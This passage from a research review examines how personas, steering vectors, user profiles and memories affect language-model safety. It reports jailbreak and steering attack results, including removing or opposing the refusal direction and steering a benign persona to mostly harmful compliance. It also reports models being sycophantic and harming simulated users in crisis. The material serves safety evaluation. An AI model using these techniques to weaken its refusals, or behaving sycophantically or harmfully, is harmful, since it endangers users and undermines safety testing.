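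With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers on the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports roughly 50% in its own summary. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better with some settings. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen became more measured about AI consciousness, and both models encouraged isolated users to seek contact with other people.

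A persona attack that succeeds 65% to 88% of the time would still succeed 26% to 35% of the time after a 60% reduction, far above the rate without a persona. The researchers also chose the capping settings using the same kinds of tests they report, so results on new attacks may be somewhat worse. All three models in the study were open models that either had no reasoning training or had their reasoning switched off, so it is hard to say how well capping would work on the strongest current assistants.

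### Other languages and trained-in beliefs

A threshold set in English does not suit other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so chance alone is unlikely to explain Swahili's low similarity to English.

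English was the only language in which the default assistant lay above the English threshold. In the other 30, capping would have altered the default assistant, generally most in languages with little text online. A monitor with the same threshold would flag ordinary conversations in all 30. Developers would need to set a separate threshold for each language.

The choice of axis matters less for steering. Yoo and colleagues combined a persona jailbreak with harmful requests in nine languages. Strong steering towards the assistant reduced how often the model gave clear, useful help from 51.1% to 22.9% of requests. When they steered away from the assistant, using a language's own axis raised harmful help by only 2.1 points more than using the English one. Nobody checked the study's machine translations, and any errors could have affected the axes most in the less common languages.

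Capping also fails to remove beliefs a model learned in training. *Social Priors* (2026) fine-tuned models on different descriptions of how AI users behave. All four versions moved away from the default along the Assistant Axis, and the one trained on antisocial descriptions moved furthest. When the researchers capped this movement, the models still endorsed the beliefs from their training almost without exception. In this case, the shift along the axis accompanied the change in beliefs but did not sustain it. Testers would therefore have been wrong to take a capped model's return to the normal range as a sign that the beliefs were gone.

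### Choosing personas with the map

A tester who has access to a model's weights can use the axis to choose which characters to test. For harmful requests, characters close to the default need fewer trials because they rarely comply. The tester can use the remaining trials on distant characters of different kinds, since ten theatrical villains may reveal less than a villain, a cult leader, a ghost and a grieving friend. A vector for a trait such as callousness might help distinguish the angel from the demon, although Lu and colleagues did not test combining such a vector with the axis.

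Distance from the default persona is a poorer guide to sycophancy, because sceptical roles lie away from the default and steering a model towards them makes it less sycophantic. It makes more sense to place candidate characters along a sycophancy vector and test some from each part of the range, along with the default.

The map covers only the 275 roles chosen for it, and a customer's companion character may combine traits in a way that none of them does. A character's position in activation space is also calculated from a sample of answers, which may not include the questions on which the character fails, so the tester still has to run the character and read what it writes.

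After release, a developer could record projections during conversations and send for review any conversation that moves far from the default. Lu and colleagues suggest a use of this kind. Many alerts would concern harmless fiction, so the developer would need a second check before interrupting anyone. Outside testers who cannot see inside a commercial model could use an open model to choose personas to try on the commercial one, but this helps only if the two models have similar weaknesses.

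## Do the weakest personas stay the same across models and methods?

The weakest personas are only partly the same across models and methods. When testers set personas by system prompt and send plain harmful requests, the personas that weaken one open model mostly weaken others too. The order changes when testers steer the model or add a jailbreak, and there is little evidence that a ranking for sycophancy carries over.

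A tester who tries 25 personas on 380 requests has to judge 9,500 answers for each model and method. If the same five personas were always the weakest, testers could share a list of them and judge only 1,900.

### Prompted personas

Li and colleagues built 25 personality profiles. Ten set one Big Five trait high or low, ten combine several traits, four draw on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, and one is neutral. They gave four standard models about 380 harmful requests in eight domains, from medical advice to violence. They also ran ten of the profiles on two models that reason before they answer.

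They ranked the personas by attack success rate in each standard model, then compared the rankings for each pair of models. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order in both models, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. With system prompts, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. The highest was between two sizes of Qwen3.5. Correlations between models from different companies ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and this range is the better guide for someone testing an unfamiliar model.

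Correlations of that size make one model's list of weakest personas useful for testing others. By Li and colleagues' figures, if a tester tried only the five worst prompted personas from Llama 3.1 8B on Gemma 3 27B, the highest attack success rate would be 50.2%, compared with 53.3% across all the personas. On Qwen3.5 27B it would be 47.0% instead of 48.3%, and on Qwen3.5 9B the five include that model's worst persona. Using only Llama's worst persona, a careless character with low conscientiousness, would work less well, giving 42.0% on Gemma.

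Individual personas can still rank very differently across models. Low agreeableness ranks 14th on Llama, at 11.3%, and second on Qwen3.5 27B, at 47.8%. A tester also can't identify the weakest personas by testing one trait at a time. On Gemma, the rates for high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism are 19.3%, 7.0% and 14.5%, but the rate for a "calm authority" persona that combines all three is 47.8%. Both Qwen models show the same pattern.

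The order also held when the researchers added five sample exchanges to the description. On Llama, the rankings with and without the examples correlated at 0.85, although the average attack success rate fell from 17.3% to 5.9%. The order was roughly the same on both reasoning models, which gave harmful answers to 21.5% and 23.3% of the requests under system prompts.

### Steered personas

Steering gives a different picture. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the 24 personas other than the neutral one.

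| Model | System prompt | System prompt and examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

Steering did the most damage on Llama, and system prompts did the most on the other three models. On Gemma, an ordinary prompted persona gets harmful answers to almost a third of requests, but someone who tested it only by steering would conclude that personas hardly matter.

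On Qwen3.5 9B, a tester who used only the method with the higher average rate of harmful answers would have missed the worst case. Steering was milder on average, but a steered "competitive achiever" gave harmful answers to 44.5% of requests, the highest rate for any persona on this model by any method. The same persona reached only 10.0% when prompted.

The low rates on Gemma and the larger Qwen may not mean that these models resist steering. Gemma's steered personas all scored between 9.5% and 11.7%, about the same as the neutral persona under a system prompt (10.7%). Li and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but they added a steering vector of the same length to all four models and checked only on Llama that it brought out the persona about as strongly as a prompt did. The same vector is a smaller relative change in a model with larger activations, so it may have been too weak on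 Gemma.

The rates are also so close together that there is almost no ranking to compare. The paper's appendix reports a correlation of 0.70 between the steered rankings on Llama and Gemma, which would mean that personas that are weak under steering on one model tend to be weak on the other. But the rates it lists for each persona give a correlation of only about 0.2.

### A safe persona that steering made dangerous

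On Llama, a persona high in both conscientiousness and agreeableness gave harmful answers to 3.8% of requests when prompted and 81.8% when steered. The rate rose in all eight domains, including from 4% to 100% for violence. The harmful answers were coherent and well organised, so the judge's ratings were not just a result of garbled text.

Steering might simply express the persona more strongly than prompting does, so Li and colleagues ran two checks. First, they varied the steering strength for five personas. The order was most clearly reversed at weak settings, including one where steering did less harm on average than prompting. Second, they had a judge model rate how strongly the prompted and steered versions of three personas showed their traits in answers to 50 everyday questions. The strength used in the main tests was the closest overall match to prompting.

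These checks make it unlikely that strength explains the whole gap, but they are not conclusive. Five personas are very few for a rank correlation, and the match in strength was loosest for the conscientious and agreeable persona.

The reversal is also less general than this one persona suggests. Across all 24 personas on Llama, the prompted and steered rankings correlate at −0.37, which could be chance (p = 0.07). An anxious, impulsive persona was dangerous under both methods, at 39.2% prompted and 73.8% steered. A tester therefore can't assume that a persona with a low rate under prompting is safe under steering, or find the dangerous steered personas by reversing the prompted ranking.

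The same persona was the worst on one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. At four times the usual steering strength, the persona's rate was 60.0%, compared with 28.8% for the neutral persona. The other reasoning model, QwQ-32B, is the same size and also comes from the Qwen family, but its overall rate under steering was only 9.3%.

### The refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain part of the reversal with the refusal direction, which researchers find in much the same way as a persona vector:

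refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this direction suppresses a model's refusals of harmful requests, and that adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, as *Minionese* (2026) recounts. A persona vector that points partly the opposite way should therefore weaken refusals, even if the character is pleasant.

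The table shows the cosine similarity between each trait's vector and Llama's refusal direction, averaged over the eight layers that Li and colleagues steered. When the similarity is negative, steering towards the high end of the trait pushes the model away from refusal, and steering towards the low end does the opposite.

| Trait | Similarity to refusal direction | Attack success, steered high | Attack success, steered low |
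|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.17 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.16 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Openness | −0.12 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Extraversion | −0.06 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Neuroticism | +0.07 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The order fits the theory fairly well. Conscientiousness and agreeableness oppose refusal most, and the persona that combines them had the highest rate. High neuroticism, the only high trait that pushes towards refusal, had the lowest rate.

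Overlap with the refusal direction doesn't fully explain how often Llama gave harmful answers. If it did, steering towards low conscientiousness should have made Llama safer than it was without a persona, but the share of requests that got harmful answers rose from 3.3% to 29.5%. All ten steering directions raised it, so steering seems to damage refusals whatever its direction, and the overlap affects how much.

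A different team, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion with other traits in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six open models and combined the steering with a simple jailbreak. In five of the models, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction strongly predicted its effect on attack success, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relation. Sycophancy vectors pointed away from the refusal direction, so steering a model to agree with users generally also made it more likely to help with harmful requests.

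But when Li, Fastowski and colleagues removed the overlapping part from each vector, the effect on attack success shrank by only about 15% to 25% in those five models. They suggest that either refusal depends on more than one direction or later layers rebuild the part they removed. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the first explanation. It extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, and the cosine similarities between them were typically only 0.4 to 0.6.

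A tester with access to the weights can still use the overlap as a quick way to decide which personas to steer first. But a persona with a favourable overlap can still be unsafe. Steering Llama towards low conscientiousness pushed it towards refusal, yet raised harmful answers ninefold.

### Adding a jailbreak

Even when personas are set only by system prompts, their ranking can change when the requests include a jailbreak. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models one persona for each Big Five trait. They prepared three kinds of jailbreak against the default assistant and reused them unchanged under every persona.

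The conscientious persona raised the success rate of one jailbreak on Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%, but raised another's by only 4 points and had no effect on the third. On the larger Llama 2 13B, the conscientious persona made no difference to the first jailbreak, and the open-minded persona was the most vulnerable to it, at 38%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the default assistant was more vulnerable to that jailbreak than any persona, at 90%, while the extraverted persona lowered the rate to 38%.

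High conscientiousness was one of the safer traits in Li and colleagues' prompted tests. A list of personas based on plain requests would probably have left out the one that mattered most on Llama 2 7B.

The wording of the prompts does not explain all of this. Park and colleagues rewrote each persona ten ways for Llama 2 13B, and the traits ranked in the same order by average success rate as they had with the original prompts. The character therefore makes a consistent difference on one model under one jailbreak, but that difference is not the same on other models or under other jailbreaks.

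The study can't show how much the ranking changes between models in general. Each rate rests on only 50 requests, and on three of the seven models the first jailbreak worked at least 90% of the time under every persona, which leaves little difference between personas to rank. The models are also old. Plain harmful requests never succeeded under any persona, even on Llama 3.1 8B, where Li and colleagues' prompted personas averaged 17.3%. The two teams used different requests, persona descriptions and judges, any of which could explain the gap.

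Prompted personas may also work partly by affecting refusal. In Llama 2 13B's activations just before the answer begins, Park and colleagues found a direction that separates successful from failed jailbreaks. A persona's average position along this direction had a correlation of 0.94 with its attack success rate across the five personas and the default. For 15 everyday roles that users had shared online, the correlation was 0.61. This is only an association, since the researchers didn't test whether moving the activations changes the outcome.

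### Why one study found no transfer at all

Zhang and colleagues concluded that persona effects do not transfer between models, because they found a correlation of 0.006 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Nova Lite. Li and colleagues found correlations of 0.71 to 0.96, but the two studies correlated different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

The 0.006 figure covers 35 combinations of seven conditions and five tasks. Only one task measures sycophancy; the others are school mathematics, finding bugs in code, creative ideas and critical analysis. So neither study tested whether a ranking by sycophancy matches a ranking by harmful compliance.

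Claude's sycophancy barely changed with the persona, so its ranking of personas could match another model's only by chance. Both models had perfect scores in mathematics, so that task couldn't show whether their weakest personas were the same.

Zhang and colleagues also used 20 questions per condition and task, so a single answer can reorder several personas. Li and colleagues used about 380 requests per persona and tested four standard models, which gives six pairs of models to compare instead of one. I would trust their correlations for prompted personas and plain harmful requests, but I consider it unknown whether sycophancy rankings transfer.

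*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of everyday opinions and decisions, found something in between. It varied 57 attributes, such as a person's stated tolerance for risk, and measured how each one shifted a model's choice between two answers. The models came from seven open families and had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Predicting a model's persona effects by copying them from another model removed about 47% of the squared error from assuming that personas have no effect. Scaling the effects found in the same model before post-training removed 62% to 79%. Some of what a tester learns on one model is therefore useful on the next, but measuring the new model is better.

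Zhou and colleagues also tested whether post-training changes persona effects in the same way in different models. They borrowed the pattern of changes from one model, scaled it to fit another, and compared its predictions with those from a single multiplier for all attributes. The borrowed pattern predicted worse than the single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases, significantly so in 29. One developer's training may therefore change a model's response to personas differently from another's.

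### Fine-tuned personas

Fine-tuning also raises the question of whether a character that a company trains on one subject appears in others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on sycophantic answers or unsafe advice. Each time, they trained on one domain, such as legal advice, then measured how often the behaviour appeared in that domain and in others.

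They repeated this with many training settings and found that the rates in two domains follow a simple rule. It uses the probit function, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The probit-linear relation is:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

The researchers fit a and b separately for each pair of domains. Suppose a is 0 and b is 0.5. A behaviour that appears in 84% of answers in the training domain has a probit of 1. Half of that is 0.5, which converts back to a rate of 69% in the new domain. If a is 0 and b is 1, the two rates are equal.

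Models that learned to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about the law were almost as sycophantic about medicine, finance, security and sport. Unsafe advice usually spread less completely to other domains, and how far it spread depended more on which domains were involved.

The rule also carried over between models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it on four models and used it to predict the fifth, it explained most of the variation in sycophancy, with a median R² of 0.94 (1 would be perfect). For unsafe advice the median was 0.67, and in 7 of 50 cases the prediction was worse than using the fifth model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours, so the rule is better for deciding where to test than for certifying how often a behaviour occurs.

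A company may want to keep a trained behaviour from spreading beyond the training domain. Training only the last three layers limited the spread of unsafe advice when the model had learned that behaviour well, but made little difference to the spread of sycophancy. Changing the usual training settings reduced the spread mostly by weakening the behaviour in the training domain too.

The sycophancy domains may be more alike than their names suggest. In the paper's examples, the user gives a name and states a mistaken belief, in both law and medicine. A model could learn to agree with messages of that form, whatever the subject. The results don't show whether it would also praise bad work or give in after a long argument.

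Steering can also spread bad behaviour. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) made steering vectors from the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's. Adding these vectors caused misbehaviour on unrelated tasks, so testing a steered model only on the task it was steered for could miss much of the misbehaviour.

### Which tests matter for which model

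How much of this a tester needs to check depends on who can change the model and how.

| Access | Ways to set a persona | Most useful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed service, ordinary access | System prompts and example dialogues | A shared list of prompted personas, the product's own persona, and both again with jailbreaks |
| Closed service that offers fine-tuning | The same, plus fine-tuning on the provider's terms | The same tests on each fine-tuned model, including subjects outside the training data |
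| Open weights | All of these, plus steering | All of these, plus a separate search for weak steered personas on each model |

Customers of a closed service cannot access the model's activations, so a high attack success rate under steering is not an immediate threat from them. The provider should still run steering tests if it uses steering to shape the product's character or if someone might steal the weights. Li and colleagues steered only open models, and Zhang and colleagues tested closed models only with system prompts, so neither study shows how a closed model behaves when steered.

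Anyone can steer a model with open weights, but a deliberate attacker hardly needs a persona because they can remove the refusal direction itself. Steering tests are more useful for protecting well-meaning companies. A company that steers its AI tutor to be organised and kind could weaken the model's refusals without realising it, and testing the same character with a system prompt would not reveal the problem.

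When to test for weak personas also depends on how the model is released. A closed provider can add a persona to its tests after a customer reports a problem, then change the model for everyone. A developer that releases open weights cannot recall the copies, so it has more reason to search for weak steered personas before release.

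## Do worst-case results predict behaviour in ordinary use?

A worst-case result is a poor predictor of how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because it does not account for how many people use the persona that caused the failures. No published study seems to have compared a model's score under its worst persona with its failure rate after release. But researchers have tested models in conditions closer to real products, with a user's profile in the prompt, memories of earlier chats or a companion character. In some of those products, people routinely use personas that make the model more likely to fail.

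### Weighting failures by use

Training a model to behave better under a persona that almost nobody would write may improve its worst-case score without helping any customers. The usual reply is that even rare personas appear often in a large product. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, a persona used in one in a thousand appears 100,000 times a day.

Both points fit into one formula. Let w(p) be the share of conversations that use persona p, so that the shares add up to 1:

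expected failure rate = w(p0) × S(m,p0) + w(p1) × S(m,p1) + ... + w(pn) × S(m,pn)

This invented example has two models and three personas.

| Persona | Share of conversations | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 95% | 2% | 6% |
| Companion | 4.9% | 10% | 8% |
| Cult leader | 0.1% | 60% | 20% |
| Expected failure rate | | 2.45% | 6.11% |
| Worst-case rate | | 60% | 20% |

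Model A has the lower expected failure rate, but model B does better in the worst case. Across 100 million conversations, A fails about 2.5 million times and B about 6.1 million times, but 60,000 of A's failures occur as a cult leader, compared with only 20,000 of B's.

The formula treats all failures as equally bad. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses a definition of risk from safety engineering that combines the probability of a violation with the severity of its consequences. In the example, a failure as a cult leader would have to be about 93 times as bad as any other failure for B to be the safer model. A difference that large is unlikely if every failure is flattery, but plausible if the cult leader gives out instructions for a poison.

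The weights also depend on the product. On a role-play app where 70% of conversations use the companion persona and 30% use the cult leader, A's expected failure rate is 25% and B's is 11.6%, so B is safer by both measures.

For harms so serious that one case is too many, the expected rate can be misleadingly small. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a measure they call aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n prompts produces the harmful behaviour. If q1 to qn are the chances for each prompt, then:

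aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × ... × (1 − qn)

Suppose a persona appears in one conversation in a million and leads to a catastrophic answer 1% of the time. The expected rate is one in 100 million conversations, which would round to zero in most reports. Over 100 million conversations, though, the chance of at least one catastrophic answer is about 63%.

### How many assistants play a character

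There is little public data on how common each type of use is. *State of AI* (2026) analysed a year of traffic, to November 2025, on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) handled by open models, and programming made up 15% to 20%. Closed models handled about 42% of all role-play traffic by late 2025, so companies that sell closed models can't leave the issue to open-model developers.

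These figures overstate how common custom characters are among the general public. Role-play conversations may be long, which would raise their share of tokens above their share of users, and the category includes games and stories as well as lasting characters. OpenRouter's data also leaves out conversations in a laboratory's own app.

The audience for custom characters is large. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2026) lists 16 websites where people chat with characters that other users have written. Together the sites get more than 320 million visits a month, though one person may account for many visits. Replika, an app that gives each user a single companion, has about 542,000 monthly users.

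None of this gives the share of a general assistant's conversations that use a custom persona. Its developer could estimate it by sampling system prompts and sorting them by character. Without that estimate, outsiders cannot calculate the expected rate.

### Characters that people choose

Wei and colleagues asked characters on the 16 sites 5,000 questions from a safety benchmark. On average, 65.1% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models. The rates for the sites ranged from just under 39% to about 80%, while every general model stayed below 25%. The gap was especially wide for false beliefs, where the general models almost never failed and the typical site failed on about 60% of questions.

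The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the character. Many of these sites have fine-tuned their models to stay in role and allow sexual content, which could weaken safety under any persona. But characters on the same site differed from each other by more than chance would explain, so the persona probably matters too.

Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 sites, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Weighting characters by use would therefore raise the failure rate above the simple average on most of these sites. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures may make characters less appealing, which would give the sites little reason to adopt them.

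They also trained a program to pick out the less safe characters from features such as occupation, personality and relationship to the user. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of unsafe characters the program catches with the share of its warnings that are right. This is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' view that nobody can spot a risky persona by reading its description, at least for unsafe content on these sites, but Zhang and colleagues measured sycophancy, which may be harder to predict.

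Wei and colleagues chose the benchmark's harder "attack-enhanced" questions, so 65.1% is not the share of normal conversations that go wrong. The study shows that many people use weak personas, but not how often those people ask something that exposes the weakness.

### Companions and users in distress

Newer models can play companions much more safely, though some are far safer than others. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten models play companions designed for simulated users with various backgrounds and troubles. They created 1,300 combinations of user, companion and situation, and ran each at four conversation lengths.

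Unsafe behaviour appeared in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones. At seven turns, the rate was 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 8.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 57.9% for the open model Qwen3-32B. In 84% of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, the first unsafe reply came after the opening turn, so a single-turn persona test could have missed most of them.

A low overall rate can also hide a weakness specific to relationships. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 3.8% across all lengths and kinds of harm, but 27% in situations involving infidelity. Tests built around weapons, hate speech and other general harms would not reveal this.

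These rates are higher than a random sample of companion users would produce. The simulated users were instructed to press for a particular harmful behaviour, and Liao and colleagues chose the model that played them partly because it provoked the most failures. They didn't test a default assistant for comparison, so we can't tell from the study how much of the harm came from the companion character.

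In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested Replika itself in its boyfriend and girlfriend modes. They simulated nine users with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, and had a clinical psychologist review the user descriptions. Each simulated user first exchanged 40 friendly messages with the app, because companion apps can treat new accounts differently.

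Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when users with eating disorders talked about compensating for food they had eaten, and 56.2% when users with post-traumatic stress talked about substance use. Its replies mostly expressed curiosity and care, and almost never disapproval. Replika's character is warm and attentive, so it would not appear on a list of obviously bad personas.

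A general assistant without a companion persona can do as badly as a companion app. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated users in crisis and counted harmful responses as red flags. Companion apps reached five or more flags in 58% to 95% of trials, depending on the set-up. Grok 4.3, a general assistant, did so in 82.5% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10%. For a person in crisis, the choice of model may therefore matter more than whether the product is marketed as a companion.

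Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of trials, but recognising it didn't prevent the harm. Claude Sonnet 5, the safest system tested, still had at least one red flag in 46.7% of its trials, so it would look much worse if any flag counted as a failure than if only repeated flags did.

### When agreement counts as a failure

To measure the effect of a user profile fairly, a tester has to distinguish sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by assessing the user's claim before assessing the model's answer.

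The method labels each claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or a matter of personal values. A judge model then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The answer counts as "inappropriate agreement" only if the claim calls for correction and the model fails to challenge it. If a model agrees with one user that regular exercise is good for the heart, and with another that it makes blood-pressure tablets unnecessary, only the second answer counts as inappropriate agreement.

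The judge model matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples. The method also counts strong disagreement with a valid claim as a separate type of error.

The distinction complicates the common explanation that human raters teach models to flatter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human preferences and found that people favoured the more validating answer only slightly, often in cases where validation was appropriate. Results varied across the datasets for invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters. Raters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points in one dataset and disfavoured it by 2.3 points in another.

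### What a user profile changes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written as if from a particular invented user and meant to get the model to agree. They varied what came before the message. The table shows how inappropriate agreement changed relative to messages with no added context.

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
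| The user's own profile | +6.97 points |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 points |
| The user's profile, then long technical text | +2.42 points |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Another user's profile | little change |
| Long technical text | −1.45 points |

Long conversations about mathematics, science and coding slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. Knowledge of the particular user explains at most part of it, because conversations with other people also raised inappropriate agreement. Personal talk may shift a model towards a more accommodating style of writing, as emotional messages do in persona drift, but the study did not examine the models' internals.

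The user's own profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement on all 14 models, by 0.3 points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 on GPT-4o mini, so the average of seven points describes few of the models well. How users expressed themselves mattered even more. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

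In the same study, researchers also trained a small Llama model with a judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One of the judge's automatically written rubrics rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Rewarding these values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than rewarding their opposites, and the difference for supportiveness was 5.98 points.

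The training experiment used one small model and values selected because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, while the profile experiment used 14 mostly commercial models, so the results don't show that profiles matter twice as much as the assistant's character. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the profile experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often deployed assistants fail, because real memories are often sparse or noisy.

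### Patients, students and experts

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* shows how much the user's role can matter in medicine. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, on 200 invented cases in which nine kinds of user challenged correct treatment advice.

Overall, 7.1% of responses were sycophantic. The rate ranged from 2.4% to 15.3% by model and from 1.7% to 19.3% by user role, with medical students highest. A company building a study aid for medical students should therefore plan around 19.3%, although a general health service with few such users could reasonably give that figure less weight.

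The study groups medical students with vulnerable users, but students can also claim some expertise. The models may have deferred to the student's apparent knowledge or tried to encourage a learner. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to reason before answering often reasoned their way to accepting a wrong suggestion from an authoritative user. A clinical test that included only vulnerable users could miss that failure.

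### The same profile, a different role

User profiles don't always make a model more compliant. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models with and without a randomly chosen user profile. A judge model compared the two answers, so a result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

When users asked for personal advice, the answer written with a profile was more accepting of the user's framing than the one written without it in only 26.8% of comparisons. The models used the profile to question how the user saw the problem. In debates, where the model defended a position against a user, the answer written with a profile was more open to the user's view in 70.4% of comparisons. Neutral text irrelevant to the user had no significant effect on the one model tested with it.

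In both settings, models took a softer tone when they had a profile. They validated feelings and hedged more, even while they challenged the user's framing. A test that counts warmth as sycophancy would have shown sycophancy rising in the advice conversations, when it fell.

Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the assistant's role, which was adviser in one setting and peer in the other. This is plausible, but the two settings also used different questions and measures. The task implied each role, without explicit instructions to adopt it. A cleaner experiment would ask the same question in both roles, with and without the profile.

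If the explanation holds, a tester can't measure the effects of a persona and a user profile separately and then add them. A profile that makes an adviser persona more independent might make a companion persona more compliant. The failure rate then depends on the model, the assistant's persona and the user together, so S(m,p) becomes S(m,p,u), where u is the user profile.

### Memories that make a harmful request look innocent

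An assistant's ordinary memories of a user can also weaken its refusals. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless memories of a user's hobbies, work and plans, then sent them harmful requests. In one example, memories of hiking led an assistant to treat a dangerous request about fire as a question about campfires. Guo and colleagues call this "intent legitimation".

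They tested five models with five memory systems. Each system supplied three memories per request, and the comparison used the same prompt without any.

| Model | Harmful answers, no memory | Harmful answers, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

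The relative increases range from 15.8% to 243.7%, though the largest is easier to interpret as a rise from 9.0% to 30.9%. Systems that stored detailed episodes generally did more damage than one that stored abstract summaries.

The content of the memories mattered more than their number. When the researchers added conversations about a single theme, such as money trouble, to the memory of one GPT-4o system, harmful answers rose mainly for requests related to that theme. This supports their explanation that a related memory suggests an innocent reason for the request.

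Memories accumulate without anyone trying to attack the model, so this weakness could affect many more people than a villain persona does. But the study tested harmful requests, which most users never send. It measures how memories change the response to those requests, so predicting behaviour in ordinary use would also require knowing how often such memories and requests occur.

### Can a stress test become a forecast?

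GPT-4o mini appears in enough studies to allow a rough comparison. A persona found by search removed nearly all its refusals, a user profile increased its inappropriate agreement more than any other model's, and it was among the three least safe companions at seven turns. These results suggest that weakness under one kind of pressure predicts weakness under another, but memories increased its harmful answers by the fewest points of the five models in Guo and colleagues' tests. Results from one old model are also weak evidence for a general pattern.

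Forecasting works better when the test resembles use. When Williams and colleagues tried their replay method on GPT-5.4, they correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. When OpenAI substituted public conversations for its own data, the test also reproduced a habit specific to GPT-5.1 Thinking, using web search as a calculator, at about the rate seen in deployment.

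Jones and colleagues estimate the risk of failures too rare to show up in replayed conversations. They measure each test prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, however small, and extrapolate from the ten highest. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also made reliable forecasts for unseen prompts after measuring 30% of a set of 7,725.

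Both methods assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. Searching for the worst persona breaks that assumption, so the result can't be used directly in either method. The tester could instead sample personas from real system prompts and extrapolate to the worst persona that a larger group of customers would use. Neither study tried this with personas.

### What to test first

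For a general assistant that remembers its users, profiles and memories deserve attention before unusual personas because they are part of normal use. A matching profile also increased inappropriate agreement in every model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested. These results show that a developer can miss common failures by testing only the default assistant with an anonymous user. They don't show that assistant personas are harmless, since most of the user-side studies didn't change the assistant's character.

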